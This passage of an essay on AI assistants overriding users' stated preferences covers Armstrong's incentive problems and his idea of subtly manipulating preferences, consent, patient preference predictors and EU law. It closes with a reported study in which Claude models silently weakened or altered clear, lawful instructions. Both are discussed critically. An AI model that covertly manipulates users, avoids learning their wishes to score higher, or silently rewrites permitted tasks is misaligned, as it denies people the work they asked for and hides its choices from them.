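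The condition still leaves a loophole. Suppose the assistant doesn't yet know which kind of table will be easy to get tonight, but will find out before it books. It will score 3 points if Ruth wants the easy kind and gets it, and 1 point if she wants the hard kind and gets it. It also expects that, if it asks, Ruth will name whichever is harder to get. If it never asks, it can book the easy kind and be right half the time, for an average of 1.5 points. If it asks, it will have to book the hard kind and score 1. It therefore does better by not asking, even though its overall probability that she wants quiet is 50% whether or not it asks.

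Armstrong closes the loophole by requiring the condition to hold given any fact h:

E[P(u | h, a)] = P(u | h)

Given that quiet tables are easy to get, asking would move the probability that Ruth wants quiet from 50% to 0, which the stronger condition forbids. An assistant that met this condition would already assume that she wants the harder table, so it couldn't gain anything by staying ignorant. Armstrong's own example, "Cake or Death", named after a comedy sketch, involves an AI that isn't sure whether it should bake cakes or kill people. If killing is easier, the AI has a reason to avoid anyone who would tell it that it should bake cakes.

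Critics replied that the problem disappears if a system treats people's wants as fixed before it acts. A leading question then changes only what Ruth says, and the assistant has no incentive to elicit a misleading answer. Armstrong answered that most proposed systems don't meet this requirement. If a system assumes that people are perfectly rational and threatens someone with a gun until they say they are extremely happy, it will conclude that they enjoy being threatened.

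The critics' solution is also limited if Ruth has no settled preference and forms one when the assistant asks, because the leading question then really changes what she wants. An accurate model of her would predict this change, so better modelling alone wouldn't satisfy the condition. Designers would also have to limit how far the assistant may influence her, or stop it from scoring higher when she wants something easy.

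Armstrong doesn't know how to build a system that satisfies the full condition, and thinks the condition may be too strict to be useful. He also describes a simpler design in which an adjustment to the AI's score exactly cancels whatever the AI would gain or lose when its goal changes. The AI then has no reason to cause or prevent the change. But it also has no reason to learn what people want, and would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

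### Armstrong's suggestion of subtle manipulation

In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong suggested that if designers were confident that a model of someone's preferences was "pretty safe", they might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" the person's preferences towards the model. When a reader asked why, he replied that people's preferences are inconsistent, and that someone whose AI tells them their true preferences will probably insist that the real ones are slightly different. The manipulation would avoid this reaction.

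Armstrong has a point about the reaction, since Ruth may have worse evenings if she rejects every conclusion that comes from a machine. He also offered the idea tentatively and expected people's other preferences to stop the AI from forcibly rewriting them.

The reader suggested letting people rebel at times and change the model if they want to. They might learn over time that overruling it on a whim doesn't serve them well. But if they found out that the AI was manipulating them, they might rebel even more and trust it less. Ruth would also have reason to doubt everything she had agreed to, including the corrections that were right.

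Keeping the manipulation secret would avoid the loss of trust, but a more basic problem would remain. Designers have to know that the model is safe before they let the AI manipulate anyone, and people's honest objections are one of the few ways to find out that it isn't. Once the manipulation starts, the AI can get people to agree whether its model is good or bad. Armstrong's 2015 condition might not prevent this, because it protects the AI's process of learning its goal. If the model is already final, manipulating Ruth changes her but not the AI's goal.

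### Telling recognition from suggestion

A company could test how strongly its users' agreement indicates that a correction is right by including false corrections as controls. It would tell some randomly chosen users what the model had concluded about them and tell others the opposite. If 80% accepted the real conclusions and 75% accepted the false ones, their agreement would be only weak evidence that the model was right.

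Strandberg and colleagues found that false corrections can have lasting effects, so the company would have to tell people the truth soon afterwards. In a gentler version without the lie, the assistant shows Ruth two descriptions, one based on her records and one based on another diner's, and asks which is hers. If both could describe almost anyone, she will be right only about half the time. Yun and colleagues' comparison couldn't show whether people would have recognised the AI's chart among strangers' charts, because both charts each person saw were their own.

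Asking again later would catch a temporary shift like the one Rahman and colleagues found. But a delay isn't enough by itself, because 41% of the accepted political answers in the Swedish experiment were still on the wrong side a week later. Rahman and colleagues also suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, or collecting them in some other way. If Ruth had written down what she wanted before the assistant said anything, her later answers would show whether she had changed her mind, but not whether the change brought her closer to the truth.

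Sealed predictions are a better test of whether a correction was right than the person's acceptance of it. Suppose the assistant predicts how much Ruth will enjoy each of her next ten dinners, five in quiet restaurants and five in lively ones, and stores the predictions where nobody can change them. Ruth rates each dinner the next morning and sees the predictions only after the last rating, so they can't influence her ratings. Sealing a prediction of whether she will say she prefers quiet places would be less useful, since the dispute is about whether that is true.

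The predictions should also be more accurate than other diners' average ratings of the same restaurants. Otherwise, their accuracy may show only that most people like good food. The assistant shouldn't choose the restaurants, because it could make its predictions come true by picking excellent quiet places and bad lively ones.

These tests could also show that a person had no preference until they were told of one. Suppose researchers told half of a group of undecided diners that they preferred quiet restaurants, and the other half that they preferred lively ones. If both halves agreed, enjoyed the kind they were told they preferred, and still preferred it a year later, the researchers would have given them a preference instead of discovering one. If the same thing happened to Ruth, her sincere "I think you're right" would be true, but only because she had believed the assistant.

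## What people would have to consent to

Ruth could settle the question of authority by giving the assistant permission to overrule her. People often give each other this kind of permission, as when a driver hands his car keys to a friend before a party or an investor lets a fund manager trade shares without asking. If Ruth did the same, she couldn't complain that the assistant had no right to change her booking. But the assistant might well do more than she agreed to.

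### Three permissions

Ruth might let the assistant build a model of what she wants, act on that model when it conflicts with what she says she wants, or use it to change what she wants. Agreeing to one of these doesn't commit her to the others.

| What Ruth permits | Example | What she hasn't agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Building a model of her wants | The assistant reads her old bookings so that it can suggest restaurants | Changing a booking she has made |
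| Acting on the model against her word | The assistant cancels takeaways she orders after midnight if it predicts that she will regret them | Persuading her to stop wanting them |
| Changing what she wants | The assistant suggests a new vegetable dish every week until she likes vegetables | Cancelling the burger she orders on Saturday |

The last row is easy to get wrong. Someone who hires a personal trainer wants to change but doesn't expect the trainer to lock their fridge.

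Even permission to build a model involves several separate permissions. The ChatGPT users in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted different kinds of control over whether an AI system drew inferences about them, kept them and passed them on. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. A user who has told ChatGPT in one conversation that she is pregnant later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should write the message without mentioning the pregnancy.

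Permission to change what someone wants is the hardest kind to give knowingly. Ruth understands what it means to lose a booking, but she can't yet judge a change in what she cares about the way she will after it happens. She could reduce the risk by naming the change she wants and a date when the assistant must stop, limits that a general permission to improve her would lack.

### Tying yourself to the mast

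In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Some psychiatric patients make a similar arrangement, known as a Ulysses contract or self-binding directive. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the patient agrees in advance to involuntary admission or treatment in a crisis, and can't revoke the agreement in the circumstances it covers. A representative of the treatment team also signs.

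Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, explain that a person who knows mania will almost certainly do them enormous damage may prefer to let people they trust enforce treatment, even though that may be traumatic. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* reports a survey of 565 patients in the UK, 82% of whom supported these directives. Most supporters said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. About 12% of respondents rejected the idea, and some of them thought their judgement during an episode was valid too.

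Far fewer people sign a self-binding directive than like the idea of one. The Netherlands has legally provided for these directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that very few patients have completed one and that doctors rarely use one as the basis for compulsory care. An assistant's developer therefore shouldn't assume that people who like the idea of a safeguard have agreed to it.

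Clinicians and lawyers worry mainly about timing, because a directive does most good if doctors act early in an episode, when the patient may still be able to make their own decisions. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* objects to using such contracts for a condition in which the patient who resists is probably competent. If so, doctors would be enforcing the patient's earlier competent decision against a later one.

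The drinker who told his assistant last month never to order him whisky could be either kind of case. If he is drunk when he changes his mind, he resembles the patient with mania, and there is good reason to follow his earlier instruction. If he is sober, he is a competent person disagreeing with his earlier self. Whether he can take back the instruction depends on what he agreed to, so the assistant should have asked him when he gave it. He might have chosen a rule that he can cancel only when sober and after waiting a day.

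Ulysses also specified the danger, the remedy and when the remedy would end, so his crew didn't need a theory of what he really wanted. Self-exclusion schemes for gamblers work similarly. Britain's GAMSTOP lets people block themselves from licensed gambling websites for a fixed period and won't lift the block early. It needs only their identity to enforce the block. Permission to overrule Ruth whenever the AI's model indicates she's wrong is much broader, because she can't foresee which of her decisions it covers, and the model could change every week. Explicit consent can therefore license an override, but it does so most strongly when the person had that particular override in mind.

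### What she would have agreed to

An assistant without Ruth's permission might argue that she would have given it if asked. Doctors seem to reason this way when they operate on an unconscious stranger after a car crash.

Ronald Dworkin denied that such reasoning rests on consent at all. John Rawls had argued that principles of justice are those people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. In *The Original Position* (1973), Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose you would have accepted $100 for a painting on Monday, when you didn't know its value, and on Tuesday you learn that it is worth a great deal. Nobody can make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday by pointing out that you would have agreed on Monday.

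Dworkin accepted that what someone would have agreed to can point to a good reason for doing something, such as that it is fair or in their interest. But that reason has to justify the action by itself, because nobody actually agreed. The surgeon has good reasons to operate, since the operation may save the stranger's life and there is no time to wait until he can answer. Neither reason applies when Ruth orders a lively table, because little is at stake and the assistant can ask her.

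The philosopher Gerald Dworkin used hypothetical agreement more cautiously in *Paternalism* (1972). He thought rational people who know their own weaknesses would accept some limits on their freedom as a kind of insurance policy. This seems most plausible for modest limits that almost anyone would welcome, such as a short delay before an assistant carries out a 3 a.m. order to sell someone's house. It is much less plausible for a limit tailored to Ruth, because not everyone would want it and the case for it rests on a prediction about her.

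The prediction that Ruth would let the model overrule her comes from the same model whose conclusion she rejects. If the model lacks a feature for birthdays, it may be wrong both that she wants a quiet restaurant and that she would let it overrule her on a friend's birthday, so the second prediction isn't an independent check on the first.

Hypothetical consent works better as a restriction than as permission. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Its definition of deception covers creating false beliefs that people haven't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening. An imagined refusal therefore gives Claude a reason to hold back. If Claude is wrong about the refusal, it may be needlessly frank with someone who would have enjoyed a surprise, whereas an assistant that wrongly imagines permission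 may overrule someone who never gave it.

### Thanks afterwards

People often thank someone for stopping them, and Rosemary Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) gives such thanks a role in justifying the interference. Carter argues that a person's consent is what makes it acceptable to interfere with something they had a right to do, and that this consent can come before or after the interference. It is also enough if the person is disposed to consent, either when asked or once they receive relevant information. Ruth might object to losing her booking at six o'clock but accept it at seven, when she hears about her friend's bad news.

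The assistant has to act before it knows whether the person will consent. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers a case like Mill's, in which we stop a man from crossing an unsafe bridge. It argues that stopping him was justified even if he later condemns us for it, provided we didn't know he would object, but that it would be wrong to interfere again after he complains. This seems right about the bridge, and it suggests a sensible rule for software. An assistant shouldn't need Ruth's thanks to justify an emergency warning, but once she objects, it should assume it no longer has her permission.

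A more serious problem is that an intervention can produce the gratitude that is supposed to justify it. Suppose the assistant stops Ruth from buying the cottage. Three years later she has joined a choir in the city and made friends, and she is glad she stayed. If the assistant had pushed her into buying the cottage, she might have had a garden and a dog by then, and been just as glad she moved. Since she might have thanked the assistant either way, her thanks can't show that it had the right to intervene. Anyone who relies on later consent has to exclude gratitude that the intervention itself created, which may be impossible for choices that change a person's life.

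People can approve of an AI's influence while losing independent judgement, even when there is no intention to manipulate them. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be undermining users' own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. The potential for this appeared to be increasing over time, and users tended to give higher ratings to conversations where it was greater. A company that treated high ratings as consent would therefore have missed many of the conversations it should have worried about.

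### When the model disputes the permission

Suppose Ruth does give explicit permission in advance, telling the assistant on Monday, "If you're more than 95% sure I'd prefer somewhere else, change the booking." Her permission is also a reported preference, about who should decide. If the assistant treats reported preferences as evidence to weigh against her behaviour, it has to treat this one the same way.

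A person may agree to let an assistant overrule her, then behave as if she hadn't. Suppose the assistant has changed six of her bookings since Monday and she has changed five of them back. The model could reasonably infer that she doesn't want anyone to overrule her, whatever she said. It could also wrongly infer consent. If she says "Never change my bookings", the model might conclude from her many regrets that she would really like the assistant to change them.

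If she adds that the assistant should believe what she says about permission, that is a reported preference too, and the assistant could use the model to dispute it on the same grounds. Any further statement would have the same problem. At some point somebody has to treat one of her statements as a decision rather than as evidence about one. People who think her word is final can do this immediately. Those who would act on the model can do it too, but they then have to explain why her word has authority about the permission and not about the dinner.

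One explanation is that giving permission is something Ruth does, like making a promise. An assistant might predict very accurately that she would sign a contract if asked, but that prediction doesn't count as her signature. Another plausible explanation is that she knows more about how much she minds interference than about which restaurant she will enjoy. This explanation is weaker because it makes her authority depend on accuracy again, so she could lose it to a better model.

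A practical rule can avoid part of the problem by letting the assistant overrule Ruth only if she has given permission and the model shows no sign that she regrets giving it. The model can then narrow the permission she gave, but the assistant can't use it to overrule her without permission.

There is a statistical reason for this asymmetry when few people want the opposite of what they say. Suppose a million users forbid their assistants to overrule them, and 50,000 of these would lift the ban if they thought about it carefully. A model that classifies 90% of each group correctly will find 45,000 of the people who would lift the ban, but it will also pick out 95,000 who meant what they said. If the assistants act on the model, about 68% of the people they overrule will have had a real objection. Repeating the objection won't help these people, because the assistants already discount it.

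### Deciding for patients who can't speak

Doctors and relatives already have to make decisions for patients who can't express a preference. As *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* explains, most people never write down their wishes in advance, and those who do often leave out the situation that arises. In many countries, a relative then tries to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgement.

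*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen if able to decide, and a moral claim that this choice is the right one to follow. A prediction can help only with the factual question.

Relatives often guess wrong about what a patient would choose. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies in which patients chose treatments for imagined illnesses and the people who would have to decide for them tried to guess their choices. The guesses were right about 68% of the time. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that these decisions can be very stressful for relatives, who may feel solely responsible for whether someone they love lives or dies. Often no option is medically best, since the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits.

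In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical tool called a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various medical situations. When a patient couldn't speak, the predictor would compare their characteristics with the survey and estimate how likely they were to want a particular treatment. Rid and Wendler thought the evidence suggested that the predictor could predict an average person's preferences at least as well as relatives do.

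They had some reason for this. William Smucker and colleagues (2000) predicted that each elderly patient would want what most patients wanted. This was about as accurate as the guesses of the relatives and friends the patients had chosen to decide for them. Similarly, other people's average answers predicted a person's answers about as well as the digital twins did. A method can therefore score well while using almost no information about the individual.

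According to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, one of critics' main complaints about predicting a patient's preferences from race, age or social class is that treatment decisions should reflect the patient's own values. A devout woman of 80 may want every possible treatment even if most devout women of 80 don't.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responds with a version that learns from the individual. This personalised predictor, or P4, would be a language model trained further on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, and on other personal information, such as past treatment decisions. It would answer the complaint about statistics if the writing contained enough about the patient's values.

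Most people's emails contain nothing about ventilators. The P4 is most useful when the patient left many small clues that no relative has time to find. If the patient never discussed anything relevant, the P4 has to fall back on what people in general want, and if the patient wrote a clear message about ventilators, a relative could just read it. Earp and colleagues proposed the P4 but did not test its accuracy. Research on digital twins gives some reason to doubt it, because personal profiles improved the twins' predictions very little.

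The philosopher Jakob Mainz (2023) objected that a patient may have preferences about how others decide for them, as well as about treatment. Someone could want no ventilator and also want no algorithm to make that decision. Using a predictor would then violate the second preference, even if it correctly identified the first. Relatives could use another predictor to estimate whether the patient would have accepted the first, but that brings back the regress and isn't much help to someone who objected to the method.

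Patients seem to care who decides, even if it means a less accurate decision. Christina Puchalski and colleagues (2000) asked people in two large American studies of hospital patients what should happen if they lost the ability to decide about resuscitation. About 71% of those in a study of very old patients, and 78% in a study of seriously ill ones, would rather have their family and doctor decide than have their own stated preferences followed. These patients were allowing particular people they trusted to depart from their stated preferences, and that permission doesn't extend to a more accurate stranger, still less to software.

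A personalised predictor would fit best where someone had asked for one. While healthy, Ruth could let a hospital build a model from her messages and show its prediction to her sister, who would make the decision. Ruth would have agreed to the model and chosen its role, and she wouldn't be objecting when it was used.

The argument for using a predictor is much weaker when the patient can understand the situation and object. An unconscious patient has given no answer, so the hospital must choose between a relative's guess, a doctor's guess and a computer's guess, and it makes sense to prefer the best one. But when a patient who is awake and competent has made a decision, medical ethics generally requires doctors to respect it even if they think it is a mistake.

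The accuracy figures aren't a reason to trust the predictor over such a patient either. Researchers score both relatives and predictors by whether they match what patients say they would want, so the patient's own answer can't be wrong by that measure, as in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment. Decisions are harder when patients are conscious but confused, as Margo's case showed, because someone must first judge how much of the decision they can still make.

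### What EU law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person, and its definition of profiling includes automated analysis that predicts someone's preferences. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data. An estimate that Ruth prefers quiet restaurants would therefore normally be personal data if a company linked it to her account.

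A company doesn't always need Ruth's consent to make that estimate. It may sometimes rely instead on its contract with her or on what the law calls its legitimate interests. If it relies on her consent, that consent has to be specific, informed and freely given, and she can withdraw it at any time. So she couldn't bind herself to permanent profiling the way a psychiatric patient can bind themselves to treatment.

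The GDPR also lets people see their data and have inaccurate data corrected. In their 2018 guidelines on profiling, EU data protection regulators applied this right to the profile itself as well as to the information behind it. But they gave the example of a medical computer system that puts someone in a group at high risk of heart disease. The classification isn't necessarily inaccurate if the person never develops heart disease, because it describes only a probability. The person may still be able to add their own statement to the record.

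The same reasoning could apply to Ruth. If she doesn't prefer quiet restaurants, a record that she does is false. But a record that she is 98.5% likely to prefer them may still be a correct calculation from her bookings, so a company could keep it and add her denial beside it. The right to correction wouldn't by itself determine which one the assistant should act on. Stricter rules apply to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan, but a dinner reservation is very unlikely to qualify.

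The EU's AI Act partly regulates AI systems that change what people want. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

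A chatbot that deceived a lonely man into giving away his savings could meet all these conditions. An assistant that asked Ruth a leading question about quiet tables probably wouldn't, because a dull dinner isn't significant harm. Subtly manipulating people towards a safe model of their preferences, as Armstrong suggests, might also fall outside the ban if the model really was safe. The Act's introductory text allows lawful medical practices, such as psychological treatment with the patient's explicit consent, so people can still ask for help in changing. But the ban also permits a great deal of influence that nobody agreed to.

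### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Companies can set stricter rules than the law does. Anthropic and OpenAI both now want their models to consider what users are trying to achieve, not just the literal words of a request, but warn against taking this too far.

Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, but shouldn't make too many assumptions about what the user "really" wants. If the request is truly ambiguous, it should ask. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way. Claude can also voice concerns about a legal but dangerous activity, but should respect the person's right to make decisions within their own life.

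Those rules favour booking the lively table, perhaps with a reminder about the noise. They are less definite about the drinker. Claude should respect his autonomy, but also consider his long-term flourishing and avoid encouraging unhealthy patterns, without being paternalistic. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, so they leave Claude to weigh these considerations. They are firmer about influence. Claude may change people's minds with evidence and sound arguments, but it must not use methods that bypass their rational agency, even when manipulating them would do them good.

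OpenAI published its latest Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent as one of five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part explains how a model should use conversations and memories to understand a person's intentions and preferences. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should adapt to what it knows about the user without generalising too far or overriding the details of the request.

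Mowshowitz also quotes a passage from OpenAI that deals directly with Armstrong's scene. OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to new information or more time to think. If someone asks for help with an angry email, it can point out that they might regret sending it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually choose "as a decision the user has already made".

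This comes close to Ronald Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts. It lets an assistant raise an idealised preference for discussion, but not treat it as settling the matter. OpenAI had already given a reason for such restraint in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. It wants its models to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in a set order of priority, rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, partly because it values human autonomy.

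Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a fair complaint about the angry email, since almost everyone would accept a quick "Are you sure?" A harder example would be a user who has sent five such emails despite the warnings, regretted each one, and wants to send a sixth.

The models may not fully follow these rules. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of its constitution, which says Claude shouldn't give someone a watered-down version of a task without telling them why.

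*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested how often AI models silently weaken or alter the instructions they are given. Each of 15 models received 145 clear, lawful business tasks, such as writing down payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. The models could suggest changes as long as they kept them separate from the draft. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructions in 42.8% of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7%. The average for the other 13 models was 5.8%.

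These tasks didn't involve a learned model of a particular user, so Claude may have been applying its own standards of fairness or caution rather than acting on what it thought each person really wanted. The effect on the person who gave the instruction is similar, though, and they can't consent to or refuse an override that nobody mentions. When AlShikh challenged Claude about 65 of these changes, it admitted in about three quarters of the cases that it had substituted its own judgement, but a user who hadn't noticed the change wouldn't have known to ask.
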